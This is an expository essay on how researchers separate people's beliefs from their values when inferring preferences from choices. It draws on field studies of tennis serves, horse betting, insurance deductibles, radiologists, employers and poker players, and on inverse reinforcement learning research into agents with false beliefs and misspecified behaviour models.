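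Researchers can check inferred beliefs against true ones by using simulated agents. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) programmed walkers with fixed preferences among 24 places. Every place was open, but a walker might falsely believe that up to five were closed. They trained a neural network to infer the walkers' preferences, beliefs and destinations from their routes, using examples that included the correct answers for all three.

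The network learned the preferences fairly well but the false beliefs badly. It scored 33 per cent at identifying places that a walker wrongly thought were closed, on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. The task is hard because a walker who stays away from a café may think it is closed or may not like it. The network's main clue was a change of habit, such as when a walker who often visited a café had recently stopped going, and that clue is missing for places the walker rarely visited.

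The score for false beliefs had peaked at 40 per cent early in training, then fell as the network became better at predicting destinations. A version that did not represent beliefs had an accuracy within one percentage point of the full network's when predicting destinations. Training a program to predict where people will go may therefore teach it little about what they believe.

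## Field studies of real choices

Doering and colleagues programmed the walkers, so they could compare the beliefs their network inferred with the walkers' actual beliefs. Economists who study athletes, gamblers or doctors see only what these people did and how it turned out. To separate beliefs from values, they look for a feature of the situation that would affect people's behaviour differently depending on whether beliefs or values explained their choices.

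### Tennis players who want to win

Observers can make a good guess at what professional athletes want. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a tennis server wants to win the game, and uses the server's choices to estimate what the server believes. The data come from a crowdsourced record of professional matches, which includes whether each serve went to the receiver's left, right or body. Most of the analysis covers ten pairings of elite players on hard courts, such as Roger Federer serving to Rafael Nadal, with roughly 1,000 to 2,400 serves each.

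One player serves throughout a game, which ends when someone has won at least four points and at least two more than the opponent. If the first serve of a point misses, the server gets a second attempt. The assumed reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The relevant beliefs are about the chance that a serve in each direction will land in, and the chance of winning the point if it does.

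Tennis servers vary the direction of their serves to keep the receiver guessing. In equilibrium, every direction a server uses must give the same chance of winning the game, because otherwise the server would gain by using the best one more often. Anderson and colleagues found unequal chances for most of the ten pairings. If servers care only about winning the game, one who neglects the best direction must either misjudge the chances or plan badly.

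To decide between these explanations, they estimated the chances in two ways. One estimate used only the results of the serves. The other also had to make the server's choices sensible, even if it then fit the results less closely. They treated this second estimate as the server's beliefs and calculated it for three kinds of planner, who looked ahead to the end of the current serve, the current point or the whole game.

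Assuming that players planned further ahead meant attributing less realistic beliefs to them. If Nadal planned whole games against Federer, his choices would make sense only if his beliefs gave him a 64 per cent chance of winning each game he served, when he actually won 79 per cent. If he planned only to the end of the point, the beliefs that fitted his choices implied an 81 per cent chance. The model in which players planned to the end of the point fitted best for four of the ten pairings, more than any other model. The model in which they planned the whole game fitted best for only one.

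However, short-sighted planning lowered the players' chances of winning a game only very slightly. The table compares the player's estimated chance of winning a game using their actual serves with their chance using the best serves, given the chances estimated from results.

| Server and receiver | Actual serves | Best serve for each point | Best serve for the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federer to Djokovic | 82% | 87% | 88% |
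| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 92% | 92% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 85% | 93% | 94% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 86% | 87% |

Nearly all of the possible gain comes from knowing the chances, so Anderson and colleagues mainly blame false beliefs. Tennis scoring magnifies the effect of small errors. If a server's chance of winning each point rises from 50 to 55 per cent, the chance of winning the game rises from 50 to 62 per cent.

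I still find it surprising that Nadal could have overlooked a gain of 20 percentage points, though some of that gain may be luck in the data. Anderson and colleagues tested the recommended serves against 500 random variations on their estimates, and these serves still did better than the players' own. But the variations clustered around the estimates that had produced the recommendations, so the test could not remove all of the luck. They also acknowledge that several earlier studies, one covering nearly 500,000 serves, found that left and right serves win points about equally often.

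A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the receiver won't adapt to the recommended strategy, which always picks the best direction. A server who uses a good serve sparingly, so that the receiver doesn't come to expect it, may have accurate beliefs. Anderson and colleagues also found mixed strategies that would be harder to detect and still beat the players' own, but they accept that only a field experiment could show whether the gains would last.

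Even the reward is somewhat uncertain. *Rules create unequal rewards* (2026) argues that good players save effort for later games by not wasting points in games they will lose. If an observer counted only the current game, a tired player who served cautiously to save effort would seem to misjudge the chances.

Even when the reward is known, the choices don't reveal everything the server believes. Rawat and Rust note that identifying the servers' beliefs also requires restrictions on those beliefs. A server who overrated all three directions equally might choose among them just as a server with accurate beliefs would. The choices are therefore better evidence of errors about which serve is best than of general overconfidence.

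### Bettors who overpay for long shots

It would be harder to assume that racetrack bettors only want money, because on average they lose it. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, used data on all 6.4 million starts in US horse races from 1992 to 2001. Someone who bet on horses at random would have lost 23 per cent of the money staked. Betting on the favourite in every race would have lost only 5.5 per cent, while betting on horses with odds of 100/1 or longer would have lost about 61 per cent. (At 100/1, a winning one-dollar bet makes a profit of 100 dollars.)

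People who bet on long shots may enjoy risk, so that a small chance of a large prize is worth more to them than its average return. Or they may care only about the average return but overrate small chances. Let p be a horse's true chance of winning, O its odds, U(O) the utility of winning at those odds, and π(p) the probability on which the bettor acts. If we set the utility of not betting to 1, a bettor who knows the chances but loves risk is just willing to bet when

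p·U(O) = 1

while one who misjudges the chances but is indifferent to risk is just willing to bet when

π(p)·(O + 1) = 1

For any odds and winning rates, the observer can choose U to satisfy one equation or π to satisfy the other. Both theories therefore fit bets on the winner perfectly. Two earlier studies had used only such bets to try to choose between perceptions and preferences, and reached opposite conclusions.

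Snowberg and Wolfers instead used compound bets. An exacta pays if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order. Suppose the track takes no cut, and bettors accept fair odds of 9/1 on a horse with one chance in ten but only 49/1 on a horse with one chance in a hundred. Now suppose an exacta is on a horse with one chance in ten of winning and another with one chance in ten of coming second if the first wins.

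| Bet | True chance | Odds if bettors love risk | Odds if bettors misjudge each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary horse to win | 1 in 10 | 9/1 | 9/1 |
| Long shot to win | 1 in 100 | 49/1 | 49/1 |
| Exacta | 1 in 100 | 49/1 | 99/1 |

Bettors who love risk care about the overall chance and the prize, so they treat the exacta like any other one-in-a-hundred bet. Bettors who misjudge small chances see two one-in-ten chances, which they judge correctly, so they demand odds of 99/1.

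Actual prices were closer to the misjudgment theory's predictions. The table also covers the quinella, which pays if the bettor names the first two horses in either order, and the trifecta, which requires the first three in order.

| Bet | Average error, love of risk | Average error, misjudgment | Bets for which misjudgment predicted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 34% | 28% | 58% |
| Quinella | 39% | 36% | 54% |
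| Trifecta | 100% | 57% | 71% |

The misjudgment theory does only modestly better, except on the trifecta, and its predictions are still far off. A further test gives stronger evidence for it. Once we know which two horses finished first and second, we can use each theory to calculate from the exacta and quinella prices how likely the favourite of the two was to win. In about 60,000 races, the misjudgment theory's predictions were positively related to the results, while the predictions based on love of risk were negatively related to them, so the favourite tended to win less often when that theory gave it a better chance.

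This is because the records give odds only for the winning exacta. Suppose horses at 4/1 and 9/1 take the first two places. The quinella pays 20/1 on average, and the exacta pays 39/1 if the 4/1 horse wins and 44/1 if the other does. If bettors love risk, they accept poor value at long odds, so the exacta's true chance must be well below what its odds suggest. Under this theory, whichever order occurred therefore had less than an even chance, given that these two horses finished first and second.

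Snowberg and Wolfers acknowledge that their evidence favours misjudgment only if bettors assess each stage of a bet separately, which laboratory experiments suggest people tend to do. If bettors instead first worked out that the exacta has one chance in a hundred and then treated this as one chance in fifty, they would accept 49/1, just as people who love risk would. This interpretation also assumes that the typical bettor is the same for every kind of bet, although people who buy trifectas may differ from those who back a single horse.

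The function π(p) is also ambiguous. A bettor who acts as if one chance in a hundred were one in fifty may have a false belief, or may know the true chance and give it extra weight when deciding. Snowberg and Wolfers accept that π can represent a preference for particular gambles, so their test cannot show that bettors misjudge the horses' chances.

### Households that choose low deductibles

The same ambiguity affects insurance, where the observer can estimate each person's risk separately. A deductible is the part of a claim that the customer pays. Households that pay a lot extra for a low deductible may dislike risk or overestimate their chance of a claim. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) studied 4,170 US households that bought car and home insurance from the same company. They knew the deductibles and prices each household was offered, and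 used the company's claims records to predict each household's chance of a claim.

In their model, the utility of a policy with deductible d and premium P is

[1 − Ω(μ)]·u(w − P) + Ω(μ)·u(w − P − d)

Here w is the household's wealth, u its utility for money, μ its predicted chance of a claim, and Ω(μ) the probability it acts on. Ordinary risk aversion affects the shape of u, because each lost dollar hurts more as losses grow. If the household acts on the predicted chance, Ω(μ) equals μ.

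Suppose a household has a 5 per cent chance of a claim and would pay up to 50 dollars more to reduce its deductible from 1,000 dollars to 500. It might be indifferent to risk but act as if its chance of a claim were 10 per cent, or it might act on the correct 5 per cent and be quite averse to risk. A choice between two deductibles cannot separate these explanations, but adding a third deductible can help.

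A policyholder who is indifferent to risk values each dollar of reduction equally, and so would pay another 25 dollars to reduce the deductible from 500 to 250. If the policyholder is averse to risk, avoiding the largest losses matters most, and the same reduction is worth only 18.61 dollars. The amount a policyholder will pay for this second reduction therefore shows how much of their caution comes from risk aversion.

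Households don't state these amounts, so Barseghyan and colleagues inferred them from how choices varied with prices and claim risks. This assumes that some of the variation, such as that due to discounts, is unrelated to how people feel about risk. They estimated that households acted as if a 2 per cent chance of a claim were 8 per cent, a 5 per cent chance 11 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance 16 per cent. At a 5 per cent chance, lowering the deductible by 500 dollars saves a household 25 dollars on average, but a household that acts as if the chance were 11 per cent would pay about 55 dollars for it, even if it doesn't mind risk. Allowing for these distortions reduced their estimate of ordinary risk aversion by about 95 per cent.

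The distortion remained when they let households differ and changed the form of the utility function. Its shape also helped them choose between theories of its cause. If people simply dislike doing worse than they expected, they should inflate small chances, but the inflated figure should approach zero as the true chance does. The estimated curve instead seemed to start well above zero, although the data contained few chances below 1 per cent.

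None of this reveals whether the households were mistaken. Let b(μ) be what a household believes its chance of a claim to be, and ω(b) the weight it gives to that belief. The data reveal only the combination

Ω(μ) = ω(b(μ))

A household that acts as if a 5 per cent chance were 11 per cent may believe the chance is 11 per cent, or may know it is 5 per cent and give it extra weight. It could also believe the chance is 8 per cent and give that extra weight. Barseghyan and colleagues say that their data cannot separate these possibilities.

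One result hints that households hold mistaken beliefs about their risk. When they allowed each household its own view of its risk, these views varied more than actual claim rates did. The views varied most for car damage other than collisions, where claims are rarest and people have the least experience to learn from. But the same pattern could arise if households differ in how much weight they give to rare events.

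Choices in this market are also noisy. When Barseghyan and colleagues simulated them, adding the estimated random errors changed the chosen deductible about half the time. They also assume that households choose each deductible separately and ignore the possibility of two claims in a year.

*Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* (Starc, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to separate people's risk from their aversion to risk using only their choices from menus of insurance plans. The method is useful when the observer doesn't know the true chances of a loss, because it doesn't require claims data or the assumption that people have rational expectations. But it can't distinguish a household that knows the chance of a loss and overweights it from one that believes the chance is higher, since both would make the same choices.

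### Radiologists who miss more and diagnose more

Insurance records show how often people made claims but not how well they could foresee them. In medicine, an observer can sometimes check a person's judgment case by case, because an illness that a doctor missed may be discovered later. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) uses this kind of check to study why some radiologists diagnose pneumonia much more often than others. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, the data include more than 4 million potential cases.

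Patients reached the radiologists almost at random, so differences in diagnosis between radiologists should not arise because some saw sicker patients. Economists usually attributed such differences to preferences, such as a greater fear of missing a case. But radiologists may also differ in skill, meaning how accurately they can tell from an X-ray who is ill.

Researchers can separate a radiologist's skill from their values by comparing how many patients the radiologist diagnoses with how many cases they miss. Suppose 20 out of 100 patients have pneumonia, and a radiologist considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm. Diagnosing a patient whose chance of pneumonia is q is then worthwhile when 9q > 1 − q, or q is above 10 per cent. The table compares this radiologist with an equally skilled colleague who considers a missed case 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and so diagnoses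 anyone whose chance is above 5 per cent. It also includes a third radiologist, who has the first one's values but less skill.

| Radiologist | Patients diagnosed | Cases missed | Pneumonia among undiagnosed patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 25 | 2 | 2.7% |
| Equally skilled, more afraid of missing a case | 40 | 1 | 1.7% |
| Less skilled, with the same values as the first | 60 | 3 | 7.5% |

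If two radiologists are equally skilled, the one who diagnoses more patients should miss fewer cases. The less skilled radiologist in this example diagnoses more patients and still misses more cases, because they find it harder to tell sick patients from healthy ones. The 60 patients they diagnose include 17 real cases, so each appears to have a 28 per cent chance of pneumonia, well above the 10 per cent threshold.

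The real radiologists resembled the third row. Chan reported in *Selection with Skills*, an earlier version of the study, that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia in more patients also missed more cases. Preferences alone cannot produce this pattern if patients are comparable. According to SIEPR, skill accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in missed cases. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* adds that radiologists considered missing a case worse than treating a healthy patient, which led the less skilled ones to diagnose more.

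This is strong evidence that skill matters, provided that assignment really was close to random and missed cases came to light equally often for every radiologist. The estimate of preferences is weaker, because skill is not the only way in which beliefs can go wrong. Under Bayes's rule, a radiologist should diagnose when

(strength of the evidence) × (odds of pneumonia before seeing the X-ray) > (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a missed case)

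Doubling the odds on the left has the same effect as doubling the harm assigned to a missed case on the right. A radiologist who overestimates how common pneumonia is will therefore look like one who is unusually afraid of missing it. The study's central comparison can show that some radiologists have less accurate information, but not whether they combine it with the right starting beliefs.

### Employers who pay one group less

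A false belief about how common something is can also look like prejudice. Economists traditionally distinguish between employers who dislike a group and those who accurately believe that its members are less productive on average. Bohren, Haggag, Imas and Pope argue in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (2019) that this leaves out employers whose beliefs are wrong. They reviewed empirical economics papers on discrimination and found that researchers had considered this possibility in only a small minority of them.

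Suppose workers in two groups each produce goods worth 20 dollars an hour, and an employer offers

wage = believed output − d

where d is the employer's dislike of working with the group, in dollars. The employer offers one group 20 dollars and the other 18. A researcher who measures output will find no difference between the groups. If the researcher also assumes that employers' beliefs are accurate, the whole gap must be dislike. But at least three employers would make the same offer.

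| Believed output of the lower-paid group | Dislike (d) | Wage offer | Offer after learning the true output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2 | $18 | $18 |
| $19 | $1 | $18 | $19 |
| $18 | $0 | $18 | $20 |

One solution that Bohren and colleagues propose, shown in the last column, is to give employers accurate information about the groups and see how their offers change. Another is to ask employers what they believe. Bohren and colleagues illustrate both with a hiring experiment.

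Giving employers information is a powerful test because it changes beliefs without directly changing tastes. It works only if employers trust the information and it covers everything they care about. An employer who accepts the output figures but wrongly expects the lower-paid group to resign sooner may still offer that group less, and the researcher would attribute the remaining pay gap to dislike.

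### Poker players after a big loss

When poker players change how they play within an evening, their beliefs or their values may have changed. In *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses* (2009), Smith, Levere and Kurtzman found that experienced players typically played less cautiously after losing a big pot. They attributed this to a wish to break even, drawing on Kahneman and Tversky's work on how people value gains and losses. On this view, winning back lost money is worth more to a player than winning the same amount when already ahead.

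Changed beliefs could also explain the finding. Suppose Alice has just lost 100 chips and again faces a 50-chip call for a pot of 100. Calling gains chips on average only if her chance of winning, p, is above one third. She estimates p at 30 per cent, so she would normally fold. If getting back to even is worth an extra 20 chips to her, she calls when 120p > 50(1 − p), or p is above about 29 per cent. She would also call if she had no wish to break even but now estimated p at 35 per cent.

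Her estimate might rise because she mistakenly thinks she is due for some luck. It might also rise for a good reason. If she lost the big pot to a weak hand that her opponent played boldly, she has learned that he bets with weak hands. Or she may expect opponents to think she is upset and try to bluff her. Better cards are an unlikely explanation over many hands, because the shuffle doesn't depend on who lost the last pot.

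Players' actions alone don't distinguish between these accounts, so the wish to break even is a plausible explanation but not an established one. A better test would compare pots of different sizes. Someone who wants to break even should be most tempted by pots large enough to recover the loss, while someone who feels lucky should play more hands whatever the pot size. Moving players to a table of strangers after a loss would help rule out explanations based on what they had learned about particular opponents.

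Racetrack data are a reason to be cautious about the break-even account. Several small studies had found that bettors favoured moderate long shots in the last race of the day, and economists inferred that losing bettors wanted to recover their money. Snowberg and Wolfers used data on far more races and found no significant difference between the last race and the others. Poker players may still take risks to recover their losses, since they are a different group of gamblers and bet against people they know something about.

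### What a wrong attribution would do to policy

The radiology study separates beliefs from values most convincingly, because differences in caution cannot make one of two equally skilled radiologists both diagnose more and miss more, however they weigh the two errors. Telling employers the truth could be just as informative, if they believe it. The compound bets are strong evidence against love of risk, but that evidence depends on how bettors combine chances. The evidence from the third deductible depends on a model that also needs a good deal of random error to fit the choices. The tennis study can assume more about values than any of the others, but its estimate of beliefs depends on the assumption that receivers would not adapt.

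The right response to a costly choice often depends on its cause.

| Choice | Response if people have poor information or false beliefs | Response if the choice reflects their values |
|---|---|---|
| Betting on long shots | Tell bettors how much they lose on average | Let them pay for the excitement |
| Paying for a low deductible | Tell customers their chance of a claim | Keep low deductibles available |
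| Diagnosing too many patients | Improve radiologists' skill | Set a common standard for diagnosis |
| Offering one group lower wages | Give employers accurate information | Penalize the lower offers |

Banning low deductibles on the assumption that households overestimate their risk would harm any household that knew the odds and wanted the protection. Publishing claim rates alone would achieve little if households already knew them. Barseghyan and colleagues' estimates are compatible with households either overestimating their risk or knowing it and wanting the protection, so a regulator can't use them to choose between the two policies.

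A campaign to correct employers' false beliefs about a group's productivity would not reduce any dislike they had of the group. Penalties could raise the group's wages whether employers acted on false beliefs or dislike, but an employer who still thought the group less productive would have a reason to avoid hiring from it.

In medicine, mistaking a difference in skill for a difference in preferences could lead to dangerous policies. According to Microeconomic Insights, attributing differences between experts to preferences has led to calls for standardized decisions. Suppose a hospital sees that the less skilled radiologist in the example diagnoses 60 patients while a skilled one diagnoses 25, blames excessive caution, and limits everyone to 25 diagnoses. The less skilled radiologist cannot tell which of the 60 patients are ill, and would catch about seven of the 17 cases among them, so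 missed cases would rise from three to about 13.

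## Learning rewards from people who act on false beliefs

The usual way for a program to learn people's goals by watching them is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Most versions assume that people take better actions more often than worse ones, and that they know what each action leads to. If someone keeps acting on a false belief, such a program infers that they want the actual result.

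Suppose Beth can walk straight to a vegetarian café or take a longer route past a noodle shop. If the noodle shop is open, she eats there and is 4 units of utility better off than if she had gone straight to the café. If it is closed, she has to walk on to the café, and the detour leaves her 2 units worse off. The shop closes on Mondays, but Beth forgets this every week and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance it is open. She therefore expects the longer route to gain her 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 2 = 3.4 units. With a noise setting λ of 1, she takes it on 97 per cent of Mondays.

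A program that assumes Beth knows the opening hours will calculate that the longer route costs her 2 units, but her choices imply that it is worth 3.4 units more to her than the direct one. The program can reconcile the two figures by giving her a reward of 5.4 units for walking past a closed noodle shop. In general,

inferred reward = true reward + (value she expects to follow) − (value that really follows)

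An assistant that used this reward would send Beth past the shop every Monday, even though she only needs a reminder that it is closed.

### A model that includes the mistake

Beth's walk is a simplified version of an example in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016). The paper's program can explain a person's behaviour by false beliefs as well as preferences. It describes an agent by the utility of each restaurant, the agent's initial belief about the state of the world (such as which restaurants are open), how noisy the agent's choices are, and how the agent treats future rewards.

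Like the student in the food-truck model, the agent revises its belief by Bayes's rule when it observes something and chooses its actions by the usual noise formula. The program calculates the expected utility of each action from the agent's beliefs, whereas the standard method calculates it from the facts.

The program uses the agent's route to infer a probability for every combination of beliefs, utilities and other traits. A small version of the calculation needs only two possible beliefs and two possible tastes. The table shows how likely Beth is to take the longer route in each case. If she doesn't like noodles, she walks on to the café even when the shop is open, so she always loses 2 units by taking the longer route.

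| | Beth likes noodles | Beth doesn't like noodles |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the shop is probably open | 97% | 12% |
| She knows the shop is closed | 12% | 12% |

Suppose an observer thinks all four cases are equally likely and then sees Beth take the longer route once. The probability that she likes noodles and thinks the shop is open rises from 25 to 73 per cent, and the probability of each other case falls to 9 per cent. The observer should therefore be 82 per cent sure that she likes noodles. If Beth then mentions that she knew the shop was closed, that figure returns to 50 per cent, because her taste for noodles doesn't affect her route when she knows the shop is closed. The standard program uses only the bottom row, where she knows this, so it can't learn from the detour that she likes noodles.

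Evans and colleagues' program found the same relationship between belief and taste, but it also had to account for temptation, which leads some people to abandon their plans. The program multiplies the utility of an outcome d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how strongly the agent prefers immediate rewards. If k is 1 and a step is a day, the agent prefers 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow, which counts as only 55. But it prefers 110 dollars in 31 days (which counts as 3.44) to 100 dollars in 30 days (3.23). On the thirtieth day, it will change its mind and take the 100 dollars.

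An agent who foresees such changes of mind may plan around them. In the original example, the direct route to the café passes a doughnut shop, so Beth might take the longer route to avoid temptation. The program therefore has three possible explanations for her route: she thought the noodle shop was open, she was avoiding doughnuts, or she was choosing almost at random.

### How people explained the same walks

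Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain the walks. Forty people saw the walk past the closed noodle shop, and 31 saw one in which the agent passed close to the café but ate at a doughnut shop, even though another branch was nearer the start. The participants knew nothing about the agent's preferences or beliefs. For both walks, the program and the participants ranked the same three types of explanation as most plausible, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. For example, one participant wrote that the walker had been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café.

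Another 120 people saw two earlier trips that suggested the agent preferred the café, and learned that it knew which restaurants were open. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. So people seem to consider what the agent knows before deciding what it wants.

In the last experiment, the agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the café, because it might have given in to temptation on the other two trips. Counting meals alone would suggest that it preferred doughnuts. Only 27 of the 50 participants (54 per cent) chose the café, so the result is weak evidence that most people would agree with the program.

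Evans and colleagues call this early work, which used a handful of restaurants on a small grid, only a first step. The walkers were imaginary, as in the food-truck experiments, so the program's agreement with people can't establish that either was right, and the researchers wanted a better standard than human judgement. The program also needed a list of possible mistakes in advance and had to consider every combination of them with every set of preferences. Much of the later work tries to reduce the number of things a program must infer at once.

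### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

If we already know what someone is trying to do, we can use their mistakes to work out what they believe. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, apply this idea to people who misunderstand how a system moves. They first give a user tasks with known goals and infer the beliefs that would make the user's actions sensible. They then assume that the user has the same beliefs in new tasks, where the goal is unknown.

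Suppose a player thinks the left arrow key moves a character down. If the player presses it when a known target is below the character, the program can infer this false belief. When the player later presses left and the target is unknown, the program infers that they want to go down. A standard program would infer that they want something on the left.

A single task is not enough, because any sequence of key presses would make sense if the player believed that every key led straight to the target. With several targets, the program has to find one set of beliefs that explains all the attempts. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the beliefs to movements that were possible in the real system. This helped when the player confused the keys in the same way everywhere, but not always when the confusion varied from place to place.

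In a test on a grid of 49 squares, the program learned accurate rewards from simulated players who had confused the keys. A standard program that assumed players knew the keys failed. Another method, which estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, which gave the program nine tasks with known goals. Without help, the participants often crashed. Their play made most sense if they believed the game ran slower than it did, which fits Reddy and colleagues' impression that the participants underestimated gravity.

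To help the players, the program used these beliefs to work out where they expected each key press to send the spacecraft, then fired whichever thruster would really take it there. The players' rate of successful landings rose significantly, and their crash rate fell significantly. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that the program's model was useful, but weaker evidence that the players held those beliefs. Unassisted players took only 18 actions a minute, compared with 84 with help. Someone who knew exactly how fast the spacecraft fell but couldn't react in time might play like someone who thought it fell slowly. Reddy and colleagues accept that people may know how a system works but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The difference hardly matters for correcting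 key presses, but it would matter to a teacher deciding whether to explain gravity or let the players practise.

The human study also tested only assistance. Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference in simulation, where they could check the inferred rewards against the true ones.

### Learning the bias itself

False beliefs about a game's physics are only one kind of mistake. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a program could learn how a person plans from data, without being given a list of biases. They trained a neural network to predict a person's policy from a map and a reward function. The program could estimate an unknown reward by finding one for which the network predicted the observed policy.

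This is impossible without assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They also had to assume either that the program knows the person's rewards in some tasks or that the person plans nearly optimally. Under the second of these assumptions, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour. Without the initial training, the program couldn't distinguish someone who pursues a reward from someone who avoids its opposite, and its average score fell from about 86 per cent of the maximum possible reward to about 3 per cent.

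All the demonstrators were simulated agents that moved around randomly generated grids containing seven squares with positive or negative rewards. Some were overconfident, meaning they underestimated the chance that a move would go wrong. The table shows how much reward a program could earn by planning with the reward function it had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum. The first three columns of results use the neural network, and the last replaces it with an exact planning calculation that includes no bias.

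| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal planning | Network assumes random noise | Network learns bias from known rewards | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 97.5 |
| Overconfident, with random noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 8.7 |

Learning the bias did best on average and never scored below 79 per cent, whereas each fixed assumption did much worse with some demonstrators. But with the overconfident demonstrators, learning the bias did worse than the better of the two fixed assumptions. These demonstrators take too many risks but still head for the best square, so a program can find that square without modelling their false belief.

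The neural network also planned poorly. For an optimal walker, the exact calculation achieved 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward, and the network that learned from known rewards achieved 86.9 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Neural networks have improved much since 2019, so that part of their conclusion may be out of date. Better networks would still need the assumptions, and the first is hard to meet because the same person may be overconfident when driving and timid with money.

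### Watching the same person in several environments

Even when people's beliefs are accurate, their behaviour in a single setting can have several possible explanations. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a location x. The agent may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from another location, y. Moving the walls can show which is true.

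Suppose each extra step reduces the value of a reward by a fifth. In the first maze, x is five steps away and y is four, and the agent goes to x. So x must be worth at least 1.25 times as much as y, though y might be worth nothing. The experimenter then adds a wall that makes the trip to x 11 steps long. If the agent now goes to y, y must be worth something, and x can be worth at most 1/0.8⁷ (about 4.8) times as much. Further mazes would narrow the range.

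Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can design any environment needs only a small number of them to measure an agent's rewards. Their method first finds the best and worst places by offering the agent choices between pairs. For each remaining place, it then offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. Because one environment can test many places at once, about 21 environments would be enough to measure the rewards of 100 places to within 1 per cent of the full range. The gambles serve much the same purpose as Ramsey's bets, but they work only if the agent knows the odds. If it thinks a 60 per cent chance of the best place is only 50 per cent, the experimenter will conclude that a place worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 is worth 0.6.

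Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that two environments are often enough when people's choices are noisy in a known way. Let π(a|s) be the probability that a person takes action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) the probability that this leads to state s′, and γ the discount factor. Every reward function that fits the policy in a single environment has the form

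r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)·v(s′)

Here v(s) is how good it is to be in state s, counting all later rewards. The observer can choose any values for v and still fit the policy, because an action may be attractive for its own sake or for where it leads. An environment with 100 states therefore leaves 100 numbers undetermined. In a second environment, the same actions lead to different places, and the same reward function has to fit both policies. If the environments differ enough, only one reward function fits both, apart from an added constant.

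This result assumes that people know how each environment works. Suppose the agent in the maze doesn't notice the new wall and still sets off for x. An observer who assumes it knows about the wall will conclude that x is worth at least 4.8 times as much as y, even if the true ratio is 2. The agent will discover the wall when it gets there, and if it turns back, the observer might realise it was mistaken. But people may never notice other changes, such as a change in the odds.

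If their beliefs don't change at all between the two environments, neither does their policy. Cao and colleagues' equations then imply that v is the same in every state, so the only reward function that fits both environments is λ log π(a|s) plus a constant. This is the extreme case that Rawat and Rust describe, and behaviour in the second environment gives no sign that anything is wrong.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a method for choosing which environments to use. The program tries each available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then picks whichever is expected to reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the paper's experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an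 equally useful reward.

Their guarantee assumes that the demonstrator behaves optimally in each environment, apart from a known amount of noise. If the demonstrator falls short of this, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to the shortfall. They suggest that a robotics laboratory could cheaply vary the mass or friction of the objects that a human operator handles. An operator who hadn't yet felt that an object was heavier would handle it as if it were light, so the laboratory should let operators practise after each change.

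### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

Every method so far depends on a model of how people turn their beliefs and rewards into actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that no such model will ever be entirely right, because building one would mean answering most of the main questions of psychology. So it matters a great deal whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward.

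Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how far a person's policy can depart from the standard models before a program draws false conclusions about the reward. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the size of the errors and concludes that very mild faults in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) similarly concludes that small biases of the worst possible kind can cause arbitrarily large errors. It also identifies conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model.

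Under the usual noise formula, a small fault can have a large effect. If λ is 1, a driver who stops at 99.99 per cent of red lights must value stopping 9.2 units more than driving on. Suppose the driver is also distracted by a phone at one red light in a hundred and fails to stop. The driver now stops about 99 per cent of the time, and a program that doesn't account for the phone estimates the value of stopping at 4.6 units. A self-driving car that used this estimate would run a red light to gain anything worth 5 units, although the driver, who values stopping at 9.2 units, would not choose to.

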